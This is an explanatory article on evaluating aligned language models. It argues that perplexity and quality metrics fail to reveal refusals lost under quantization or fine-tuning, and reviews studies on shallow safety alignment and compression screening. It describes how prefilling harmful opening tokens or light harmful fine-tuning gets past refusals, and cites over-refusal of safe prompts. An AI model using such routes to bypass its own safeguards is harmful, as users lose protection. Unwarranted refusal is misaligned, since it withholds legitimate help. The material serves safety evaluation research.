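# Measuring alignment in language models: direct tests and language-quality metrics

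## What counts as quality and what counts as alignment

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by repeatedly picking from those probabilities. Chat assistants are language models trained further to answer questions, refuse dangerous requests and avoid making things up. Researchers call a model that behaves this way *aligned*. They can test for alignment directly by sending the model harmful requests and counting the refusals, sending harmless ones and counting the answers, and asking questions whose answers are known. They also have older measures, the best known being perplexity, that take less work to run and check whether the model still predicts or produces good text.

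Both kinds of measure matter when someone changes a finished model. Suppose a team has compressed an open chat model to fit on a single graphics card. Its perplexity is within a few percent of the original model's. The team must decide whether to release it but has not yet tested it with harmful requests. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) studies an operator in this position, who monitors perplexity and accuracy but runs no safety test. One of the compressed models in the study lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. Whether steady perplexity is any reason to release the model depends on what perplexity measures.

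### Perplexity and its two uses

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text the model has assigned some probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity takes the logarithm of each of those probabilities, averages them, flips the sign and exponentiates:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

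In their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

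The team measures perplexity on a fixed reference text, often WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model only assigns probabilities to sentences that other people wrote, so the test doesn't show how the model would respond to a request.

Even as a measure of prediction, perplexity means little without its test protocol. A model can only take in so many tokens at once, so the tester has to cut a long text into windows, and tokens near the start of a window have little context before them. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports 19.44 for the large version of GPT-2 on WikiText-2 when the windows do not overlap, and 16.44 when they overlap by half. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) reports a much wider gap for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with 458.53 for separate chunks and 46.39 for a sliding window. The choice of tokens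 matters too, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that two perplexities are comparable only if both models have identical vocabularies. "Unchanged" perplexity therefore has to mean unchanged on the same text, with the same tokens and windows.

"Perplexity" can also refer to a score for a single generated answer. The model under test writes the answer, a second model (or an earlier version of the same one) assigns a probability to each token, and the score is calculated from those probabilities. Developers use such scores to compare ways of generating text or to choose among several candidate answers. The score measures how predictable the answer is under the scoring model. If someone asks for help with a burglary, a polite refusal and a clear set of instructions are both ordinary English, so either could have a low perplexity.

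The idea that probable text is good text has a long history. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, trace it to the reasonable intuition that a model trained mostly on human writing should give high probability to text that looks human. Earlier work had found that quality rises with probability only until text is about as predictable as human writing usually is, and then falls.

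Tan and colleagues derive a stronger result for aligned models. In the ideal aligned model, the probability of an answer y is proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where p is the model before training on human preferences, r(y) is a reward for how much people like the answer, and β sets how strongly the reward counts. The aligned model's log-probability for y is therefore log p(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Over a large enough sample of the aligned model's own answers, the average of that sum settles near a fixed value. So if one large sample has a higher average reward than another, its average log-probability under p must be lower. This result concerns averages over many answers, and a reward for what people like covers much more than safety. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about treating an answer's probability under an unaligned model as a sign of aligned behaviour.

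### The other quality metrics

Papers usually report perplexity alongside other measures. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference answer, in the same order but with gaps allowed. BERTScore also compares an answer with a reference, but it uses numerical representations of the words, so a synonym counts as a near match. Coherence scores compare numerical representations of whole sentences and treat closeness as a sign that the sentences fit together. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on a standard exam such as MMLU, which covers dozens of academic subjects, or ARC, which covers school science.

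These metrics are reasonable measures of what they target, but overlap with a reference is weak evidence even that an answer is true. If the reference is "the flight leaves at nine" and the answer is "the flight never leaves at nine", ROUGE-L is about 0.91 out of 1, because the answer contains all five reference words in order. Questions about school science don't test refusal, because they contain nothing that a model ought to refuse.

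### From preference training to a number

Next-word prediction alone does not produce an assistant. The textbook chapter *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. The response is a plausible continuation of the text, since lists of such requests exist, but it is useless as an answer.

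*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training that OpenAI added to GPT-3 to fix this. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and fine-tuned the model on about 13,000 prompts with these examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model that gives any answer a single score. The difference between two scores represents the log-odds that a contractor would prefer one answer to the other, so a difference of 1 means the contractor would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Finally, the language model produced answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned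 model.

The contractors preferred the result to the original GPT-3 85% of the time at equal size, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. In the first stage, one quality metric, the model's prediction loss on held-out examples (the logarithm of its perplexity), was best after a single pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because the extra training improved the reward scores and human ratings. The reinforcement learning then lowered performance on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension, until the researchers mixed some ordinary next-word training back in. Behaviour improved here while quality metrics got worse, which is the reverse of the risk facing the team with the compressed model, but it shows that the two can move in opposite directions within a single training run.

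*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, three terms that are still in common use. Being harmless includes politely refusing to help with a dangerous act, such as building a bomb. Such refusals are easy to measure. A tester sends the model a list of harmful requests, and a person or another language model labels each reply. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. AdvBench, a common list, has 520 requests.

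A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate, so the tester also needs to measure helpfulness. Askell and colleagues ask that an assistant make a clear attempt at any task that isn't harmful. Over-refusal means declining such a task, often because it looks like a harmful one, as when a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program and the model declines to discuss killing. Test sets such as XSTest combine prompts of this kind with unsafe ones. A damaged model can become too strict and too lax at the same time. When Xu and colleagues cut the stored intermediate values of one model, Yi-9B, to 2 bits each, the share of XSTest's safe prompts it declined rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, and it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

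Honesty is harder to measure because it requires comparing a statement with what the speaker believes, and Ouyang and colleagues saw no way to read a belief out of a large model. They instead measured truthfulness, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true. They measured how often the model made things up when the answer should have come only from a supplied document (21% of the time after training, compared with 41% for the original GPT-3). They also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions. They add that these measures capture only a small part of what truthfulness means.

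They had similar trouble with harm. They first asked contractors to mark answers as "potentially harmful", but stopped because this took too much guessing about how someone would later use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains violent content or denigrates a protected group.

In a test report, "aligned" usually means that a model refuses most of one list of requests, answers most of another and gets most of a third set of questions right. Askell and colleagues describe alignment more broadly, as the overlap between how two agents rank possible outcomes. They admit that this leaves open whose ranking should count and how to combine the rankings of people who disagree. They also considered adding a fourth criterion, "handleable", for a model that accepts correction and carries out instructions as the human intended, which a refusal rate doesn't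 measure. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to "human values" in general. Even within that group, two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) also raises the concern that the training may align models only "on the surface" and leave harmful tendencies that appear in subtler situations.

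The narrow measures are still the right place for the team to start. They test the behaviour at issue directly, and a model that now complies with requests it used to refuse has become less safe by any definition.

### Four ways to change a model

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 at 4 bits, but 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, so quantization rounds each parameter to the nearest one. The common formats for compressed weights are GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and quantize the key-value cache, the intermediate values that a model keeps in memory as it works through a long text. Both methods introduce many small rounding errors, which *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) treats as one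 kind of disturbance to the weights among others. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can weaken a model's tendency to refuse or strengthen it by accident.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller dataset, such as a company's support conversations. It can update all the parameters. LoRA, a variant that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original parameters frozen and trains two small added matrices. The dataset need not be large to change behaviour. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment in which mixing 500 safety examples into a large set of instructions made models substantially less harmful.

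Watermarking makes generated text recognisable later. In a typical scheme, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two halves at each step and makes the model slightly more likely to pick from one of them. Readers don't notice, but a detector with the key can count how often the text uses words from the favoured half. Because the watermark changes which words the model picks, it may also change whether a reply begins as a refusal.

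Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to the same prompt and returns the one with the best score. The score can be a reward model's rating or the answer's perplexity. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) draws several answers from a watermarked model and uses a reward model to select one, to recover alignment lost to watermarking.

Quantization and fine-tuning can change a model's perplexity on a reference text because they alter the probabilities that the model computes. Best-of-N sampling can't, because it only selects among finished answers. Neither can a watermark applied as each word is picked, if the team computes perplexity from the underlying model. In these last two cases, the behaviour may change while perplexity on the reference text stays the same, and only the perplexity of the answers could change.

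### What a proxy has to do

Perplexity is an indirect measure. Jurafsky and Martin call it an intrinsic metric, meaning that it assesses a model apart from any use. They recommend confirming an improvement in perplexity on a real task, because lower perplexity usually accompanies better performance but doesn't guarantee it. Skipping the safety test would require much stronger evidence, because perplexity would have to be a good enough proxy to replace the test.

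*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) sets two requirements for using a quality metric as a proxy for safety. First, better scores must go with safer behaviour across the model families and compression methods where the metric is used. Second, a model whose safety has fallen must not pass because its quality still looks acceptable. The paper's audit classes a compressed model as a "hidden danger" if its quality stays within 2 percentage points of the original while its refusal rate drops by 10 points or more.

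Perplexity can misrank models by safety and lead a team to release the wrong one. Suppose the original model has a perplexity of 6.0 and refuses 95% of harmful requests. One compressed version has a perplexity of 6.1 and refuses 40%; another has a perplexity of 6.6 and refuses 93%. Perplexity ranks the dangerous version above the safe one, and a team that accepts any version whose perplexity is within 5% of the original's would release the first and reject the second. Even if perplexity and refusal rate correlated strongly across dozens of other models, the team would still make the wrong choice here.

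Releasing the dangerous version is the worse of the two mistakes in that example, because the model reaches users and no later check would catch the error. Rejecting the safe version wastes some work on a model that a direct test would have cleared. A metric too weak to be a proxy can therefore still be useful as an alarm. If perplexity has jumped from 6 to 600, the team can discard the model without running any safety tests.

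## Why perplexity can stay flat while refusals disappear

A refusal can depend on one or two words near the start of an answer, while perplexity averages over every token in a long text. Suppose a reference text of 10,000 tokens contains one token that decides between refusing and complying, such as "cannot" in "I cannot help with that". Compression lowers that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 and doesn't change the probabilities of the other 9,999. The token's loss (its negative log-probability) rises by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9, or about 2.2. This raises the average loss over the text by 0.00022, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.0002. A perplexity of 6.000 becomes 6.001, but a model that samples its words would now refuse this request one time in ten instead of nine times in ten.

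This example overstates how well perplexity detects lost refusals, because the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2 don't contain harmful requests followed by refusals. If the compression changed only how the model responds to such requests, its perplexity on WikiText-2 wouldn't change.

Perplexity may barely change even if a team computes it on refusals. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) quotes a chat model's 325-token refusal to explain how to break into a house. If the probability of one decisive token in that refusal fell from 0.9 to 0.1, the perplexity of the whole refusal would rise by only 0.7%. A much smaller fall can also change the answer, because many safety tests make the model pick the most probable token every time. If the probability of "cannot" slips from 0.51 to 0.49 and a compliant word becomes more probable,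 the model writes a completely different answer, but the loss on that token rises by just 0.04.

Averaging could hide the damage compression does to refusals, but something else must make refusals more fragile than ordinary prediction. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose 3%. If only decisive tokens changed, about 135 in every 10,000 tokens would have to fall from a probability of 0.9 to 0.1 to produce that rise. The same rise would occur if every token lost 3% of its probability (0.50 becoming 0.485, for instance), which might leave every refusal intact.

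### Harmful answers can be fluent

Measuring perplexity on the model's own answers includes the words that show whether it refused. Perplexity can still stay flat as refusals disappear, because a harmful answer can be highly predictable.

In a small check, Xu and colleagues compared the perplexity of harmful answers and apparent refusals from LLaMA-3.1-8B. The model's key-value cache holds keys, which determine how much weight the model gives to each earlier token, and values, which carry the information it takes from those tokens. On 16 prompts, the model complied when the researchers compressed only the keys to 3 bits, but a safety classifier labelled its answers as refusals when they compressed both. Under the uncompressed model, the harmful answers had an average perplexity of 2.7 and were about 1,100 characters long. The supposed refusals had an average perplexity of 15.2 and an average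 length of 76 characters, and they were mostly garbled text that the classifier had mistaken for refusals. The harmful answer had the lower perplexity in all 16 cases, so a filter that kept the more predictable answer would have kept the harmful one.

This comparison uses garbled text rather than well-formed refusals, so it doesn't show whether a harmful answer scores as well as a polite refusal. The researchers also picked the 16 prompts because the two settings disagreed on them. Still, the original model, which had refused all 16 requests, gave the harmful answers a low perplexity of 2.7. It was unlikely to start such an answer, but it assigned high probability to most of the words once the answer had begun.

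Preference training gives another reason not to treat a predictable answer as a good one. Tan and colleagues derived a trade-off between an answer's reward and its log-probability under the model before preference training. If β = 0.5 and two large samples of an aligned model's answers differ by 1 point in average reward, the sample with the higher reward should have an average log-probability about 1/β, or 2, lower under that earlier model. For answers 200 tokens long, that is 0.01 per token, so the preferred sample has a slightly worse perplexity, about 1% higher.

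The chance that a sample of N answers deviates from this trade-off by more than a margin ε is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of the answers' log-probabilities under the aligned model. This bound is very weak for a single answer. Tan and colleagues also predicted, and then observed, Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship among individual items reverses when one compares groups. For example, more probable answers could tend to earn higher rewards within each batch, while the batch with the higher average probability has the lower average reward.

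The trade-off also holds for models trained on preferences without an explicit reward model, because such a model implicitly maximises a reward that can be worked out from the model itself. But the trade-off doesn't apply to perplexity measured on Wikipedia, so it doesn't explain how a compressed model can lose refusals while that perplexity stays flat.

### Safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens

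Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer and leaves the model's behaviour later in the answer close to what it was before. The 16 harmful answers fit this broader finding, which they call shallow safety alignment.

Refusals are formulaic. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Forcing the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4, from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the share fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A model that has only learned to continue text already usually follows an apology with a refusal, so safety training could succeed on the benchmark just by making the apology likely.

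One test of whether training takes this shortcut compared aligned models with their base versions on the text of harmful answers. It used KL divergence to measure how far apart the two models' predictions were at each token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

The extreme case is easy to write down. Let h₁ be the first token of a harmful answer to a request x, and let h₂₊ be the rest. The model gives the whole answer the probability

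p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂₊ | x, h₁)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product to zero by setting only the first factor to zero. If the second factor stays at 1, the model never gives the harmful answer in ordinary use, but it will complete the answer if someone supplies the first token. Real models are less extreme. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time when given the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and 56.1% of the time when given 20.

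Qi and colleagues give a plausible explanation for why safety training mainly changes the opening of a response. The people who write example answers don't write ones that begin with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored only on answers it produces itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the reward model to penalise.

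Fine-tuning experiments give better evidence than comparisons between models that the opening tokens matter causally. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six update steps, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed the most. Repeating this kind of fine-tuning with a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens, and only weakly discouraged changes to later ones, resulted in a rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. If safety had depended evenly on the whole answer, protecting five tokens should have helped much less.

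This makes the averaging problem worse for the team with the compressed model. Safety training changed the model's behaviour most at a handful of token positions, which occur only in answers to harmful requests. Errors at these positions can switch the model from refusing to giving an answer that it was still able to write fluently.

Different training can reduce this shallowness. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on synthetic answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. Its rate of harmful answers when the first 5 tokens were supplied dropped from 42.1% to 2.8%, while its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from training in stages. Its measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens averaged 9.0 across three models at positions 20 to 100 of unsafe answers,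 compared with 3.3 for direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

A model whose safety behaviour is shallow can still keep track of what it is writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the special tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and examined the model's internal activations there. Harmful and harmless content became easier to tell apart further into the answer, so the model had the information even though it didn't reliably act on it.

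Xu and colleagues looked for the same pattern under compression by finding the first token at which each newly compliant answer differed from the original refusal. In Qwen-2.5-7B, all 465 such answers differed at the first token. In Mistral-7B, 8% of 50 answers differed at the first token, 74% between the second and the tenth, and the rest later. I think the Mistral result is the stronger evidence for shallow alignment, because Mistral's perplexity was nearly flat. Qwen's perplexity at that setting had risen from 6.5 to about 45,000, so the model could barely predict text and a change at the first token is unsurprising. However, the first difference may be only a change of wording, and the turn to compliance may come later.

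### Why the same noise could hurt refusals more

Shallow alignment concerns positions in an answer. Xu and colleagues also offer an explanation based on the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes and generates text. They argue that refusal depends on a weak component of these activations, and that rounding errors obscure weak components before strong ones.

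Treat the activations at one layer as a vector h with d entries, and call its squared length, ‖h‖², its energy. Suppose refusal depends only on the part of h that lies in a small set S of r directions. The idea that r is small comes from earlier work, notably *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Write h_S for that part of the vector. Now let compression add random noise with an average of zero and the same variance σ² in every direction. The expected energy of the noise is dσ² overall and rσ² within S, so the two signal-to-noise ratios are

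SNR_full = ‖h‖² / (dσ²)

SNR_S = ‖h_S‖² / (rσ²)

The energy ratio α compares the energy per direction within S with the energy per direction overall:

α = (‖h_S‖² / r) / (‖h‖² / d)

Dividing one signal-to-noise ratio by the other cancels σ² and gives SNR_S = α · SNR_full. If α is below 1, the same noise degrades the refusal signal proportionally more than it degrades the activations as a whole.

For example, suppose d is 4,000 and the total energy is 4,000, an average of 1 per direction. Refusal uses a single direction with an energy of 0.01, so α is 0.01. If we add noise with a variance of 0.01 in each direction, the activations as a whole have a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, and the model can still predict ordinary text. But the ratio along the refusal direction is 1, so the noise there is as strong as the signal.

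In the paper's derivation, refusal directions are especially vulnerable to compression noise only if they have less energy than average, however few they are. A single direction with more than average energy would have an α above 1 and would survive noise better than the rest. The paper doesn't measure the energy of the refusal directions. Its abstract states that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to compression noise than the full representation, but this figure comes from assuming that α lies between 0.001 and 0.01. The derivation also assumes that the noise is equal in all directions and that perplexity depends on the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole vector.

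Xu and colleagues measured how much compression error falls along the refusal direction in two models, at the layer where compression did the most damage. The average was 7.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.91 in Mistral-7B, a factor of 8.2. Most of this gap comes from Qwen having about 4.5 times as much error in total. More importantly, α can't be calculated from these figures, because it requires the strength of the signal along that direction and they give only the error. The figures also don't explain silent failures, since Mistral, the model that lost refusals while perplexity stayed nearly flat, had the smaller error.

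A related mechanism has firmer support. When all the entries in a layer share one rounding grid, the entry with the widest range sets the spacing. At 3 bits, a range from −70 to 70 puts grid points 20 apart, which is far too coarse for an entry that varies between −1 and 1. If refusal depends on entries with small ranges, giving each entry its own grid should preserve more refusals. At Mistral-7B's most sensitive layer, separate grids cut the share of lost refusals from 22.3% to 6.7%. This fits the idea that refusals depend on weak signals, although separate grids also reduce error in many other entries.

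The same paper has an argument for why refusals often vanish suddenly as the number of bits falls. Suppose the model refuses whenever a score is above a threshold, and let the margin m be the score's distance from the threshold. Noise with standard deviation s flips the decision with probability Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If m is three times s at 4 bits, that probability is 0.1%. Moving to 3 bits widens the grid spacing about 2.1 times and raises the probability to 8%. At 2 bits it is 27%. If many requests have similar margins, their refusals fail at about the same point.

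Noise with an average of zero can't fully explain the lost refusals, because it pushes the score up as often as down and so can never flip more than half of them. Gemma-2-9B lost 91.8% of its refusals at 2 bits. A loss that large requires either errors that push systematically towards compliance or a failure that a single threshold doesn't capture.

### Basins in the space of weights

Unlike cache compression, weight quantization and fine-tuning change the model's weights. Geometry offers one way to picture how a model could then lose safety but keep its general ability. Every possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and the height of each point is how badly the model performs there. *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong et al., 2025) reports that this landscape looks like a basin. Within some distance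 of the trained weights, the model performs almost as before, and beyond that distance it rapidly fails.

One study measured how four abilities change as a model's weights move in random directions from their trained values. It used MMLU for basic ability, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for coding and AdvBench for safety. Each ability had a basin, a region around the trained weights where performance holds up. The basin for basic ability was always the widest and contained the others. If the safety basin is narrower, a model whose weights lie between the two edges has lost its safety but still does well on MMLU, so a team that checked only general ability would approve it.

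Whether there is a zone where safety fails but basic ability survives depends on the model. Of the three models Chen and colleagues tested, only Mistral-8B had a safety basin clearly smaller than its basic one. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B the two were about the same size, and coding failed early instead. The researchers also didn't measure perplexity, so using their results to explain flat perplexity means assuming that perplexity behaves like MMLU.

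Direction matters as well as distance. When the researchers searched for the most damaging direction instead of using a random one, all four abilities collapsed together after a very short move. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B on harmful examples for 10 steps was similarly destructive and left a model that responded only with phrases like "Sure, here is". A quality metric would have detected both failures. The damage from ordinary fine-tuning can be much less obvious. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its score on that task from 25.5 to 51.7, but also raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training barely changed Gemma's rate of harmful answers.

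Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a model's safety score can change when its weights change, but the bound is informative only for very small changes, so it can't replace a safety test. If the score holds up under random weight noise with standard deviation σ, then moving the weights a distance D can change the noise-averaged score by at most D/(σ√(2π)). For Qwen-2.5-7B they put σ at 0.003, so once D reaches about 0.0075, the bound allows the score to fall from perfect to zero. A rounding error of only 0.001 in each of 7 billion weights adds up to a distance of about 84, which is far too large for the bound to rule out a complete loss of safety.

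### When perplexity does register the damage

These arguments describe how refusals can fail while general prediction survives, but they don't imply that perplexity is unrelated to safety. Severe enough damage destroys both refusals and general prediction. In Xu and colleagues' cache experiments, compressing to 2 bits raised perplexity about tenfold or more in all eleven models, and all of them also lost a large share of their refusals.

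The paper describes perplexity as near its baseline in most models by the time alignment has collapsed, but its own figures suggest that perplexity had usually risen sharply by then. In eight of the eleven models, the mildest compression tested on AdvBench that removed more than a tenth of a model's refusals also raised perplexity almost fivefold or more, which any team monitoring it would have noticed. In the other three, perplexity rose by only 3% (Mistral-7B), 10% (Mixtral-8x7B) and 26% (Yi-1.5-9B).

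Perplexity can also rise sharply while refusals remain. Quantizing LLaMA-3.1-8B to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 6.4 to 31.0, but the model kept more than 98% of its refusals.

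## Screening compressed models with quality metrics

To screen compressed models with a quality metric, a team sets a limit, rejects every model beyond it and releases the rest. Two studies from 2026 tested whether such screening could work across many compressed models. Xu and colleagues looked mainly at perplexity, and Kadadekar at the quality of the answers.

### Perplexity limits on eleven models

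Xu and colleagues rounded the key-value caches of eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters to between 8 and 2 bits, leaving the weights unchanged. The 1,894 prompts were 840 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, the 450 safe and unsafe prompts in XSTest, 541 tests of following instructions and 63 prompts the researchers wrote themselves. A classifier called WildGuard labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance. Two people labelled 200 of the answers without seeing WildGuard's labels, and their agreed labels matched WildGuard's on 94%.

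The study's main measure is the conditional flip rate:

conditional flip rate = (requests the original refused and the compressed model answered) / (requests the original refused)

The original Mistral-7B refused 328 of AdvBench's 520 requests. When compressed to 4 bits, it complied with 50 of those, a conditional flip rate of 15.2%. The rate excludes requests that the original already answered, because including them would make the loss of refusals look smaller.

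These are some of the AdvBench results:

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity, before and after | Ratio | Conditional flip rate | Overall refusal rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 5.22 → 5.37 | 1.03 | 15.2% | 63.1% → 61.9% |
| Yi-1.5-34B, 4 bits | 4.59 → 4.73 | 1.03 | 1.8% | 94.8% → 93.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 6.43 → 30.96 | 4.8 | 1.7% | 93.1% → 96.3% |
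| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | 5.54 → 27.41 | 4.9 | 43.7% | 96.9% → 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3 bits | 7.73 → 11.72 | 1.5 | 0.8% | 99.0% → 98.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 7.73 → 2,589 | 335 | 91.8% | 99.0% → 8.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6.52 → 44,985 | 6,900 | 90.3% | 99.0% → 10.0% |

Perplexity rose 3% in both Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-34B, but Mistral lost about eight times as large a share of its refusals as Yi. Perplexity rose to nearly five times its original level in both LLaMA-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, but LLaMA lost 1.7% of its refusals and Phi lost 43.7%. Gemma-2-9B held up down to 3 bits and collapsed on both measures at 2 bits, while Qwen-2.5-7B had already collapsed on both at 4 bits.

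In Xu and colleagues' results, Qwen's perplexity rose from 6.52 in the original model to 1,803 even at 6 bits. They describe this as a 1,803-fold rise, but it is about 277-fold, which is still easy to detect.

Of the 22 models compressed to 4 or 3 bits, nine lost more than a tenth of their AdvBench refusals, and no limit on perplexity separates these damaged models from the other 13. To reject Mistral-7B at 4 bits, which was damaged, a team could allow a rise of at most 2.5%, which would also reject 11 of the 13 undamaged models. Accepting the undamaged LLaMA-3.1-8B at 3 bits would mean allowing a fivefold rise, and six of the nine damaged models would pass too. A limit of 25% works better, rejecting seven of the nine damaged models and four of the 13 undamaged ones. Perplexity therefore carries some information about refusals, but a team could only have known to choose 25% after running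 the safety tests.

### Lost refusals and new ones

The two damaged models that pass the 25% limit are Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, both at 4 bits. Neither model's overall refusal rate fell much. Mistral lost 50 refusals but gained 44 on requests the original had answered, so its rate fell by only 1.2 points. Mixtral's rate stayed at 72.7%, although it lost 10.6% of its original refusals. The conditional flip rate counts only changes in the harmful direction.

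Whether Mistral became less safe therefore depends on what the team wants to know. If the team was relying on the original's refusals of specific dangerous requests, it now has 50 new failures to deal with. But someone who sent AdvBench requests at random would get about as many harmful answers from either version. At 4 and 3 bits, every model whose overall refusal rate on AdvBench fell by 10 points or more also had a rise in perplexity of at least 26%. So the study's evidence for silent failure comes mostly from changes in which requests models refuse.

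Mistral and Mixtral also had the lowest refusal rates of the eleven before compression. A model that refuses only 63% of plainly harmful requests is probably close to the line between refusing and complying on many of them, so a small disturbance can change its answers in either direction. Results from such a model may not apply to one that refuses nearly all harmful requests.

LLaMA-3.1-8B at 3 bits looks worse on other tests. It refused 30.4% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 7.6% before compression. On HarmBench, it stopped refusing 12.0% of the prompts it had previously refused, but its overall refusal rate rose from 65.3% to 76.6%. Compression apparently made it more likely to refuse in general, including requests it should have answered. A team that rejected this model because of its perplexity would have been right to be concerned about it, but not about lost refusals on AdvBench.

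The number of bits is no better a guide. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its AdvBench refusals when its cache was rounded to 8 bits on an evenly spaced grid. When Xu and colleagues ran the model in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, it lost 30 of 99 refusals with one 8-bit floating-point format and 7 with another. These formats use some of their bits for a number's scale and keep only two or three for its digits. Perplexity also failed to reflect a loss of usefulness on the evenly spaced grid, rising by just 6% while the share of instruction-following tests that the model passed fell from 69.5% to 59.9%.

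Measures that operators watch in production can fail in the same way. Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens at a time, which a larger model then accepts or rejects. With Qwen-2.5-7B as the larger model, the acceptance rate rose from 38.8% before compression to 43.4% with a 3-bit cache. The compressed model no longer refused any of the harmful requests in the test, but an operator watching the acceptance rate might have thought it had improved.

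### Answer quality in 51 model versions

Kadadekar tested models with compressed weights and compared their safety with the quality of their output. The study covers six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in 51 versions: six baselines, 34 GGUF versions at precisions from about 8 bits down to about 2, and 11 AWQ or GPTQ versions at 4 bits. Each version received 735 prompts that tested quality, on tasks such as summarising and coding, and 468 that tested safety. The safety prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to trick the model into complying), truthfulness and social bias.

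The 2-point limit in the paper's "hidden danger" rule applies only to falls in quality, so a version whose refusal rate drops by at least 10 points counts even if its quality rises. A "near-hidden" danger allows quality to fall by up to 5 points. Nine versions met the main rule and one met the looser one:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
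| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
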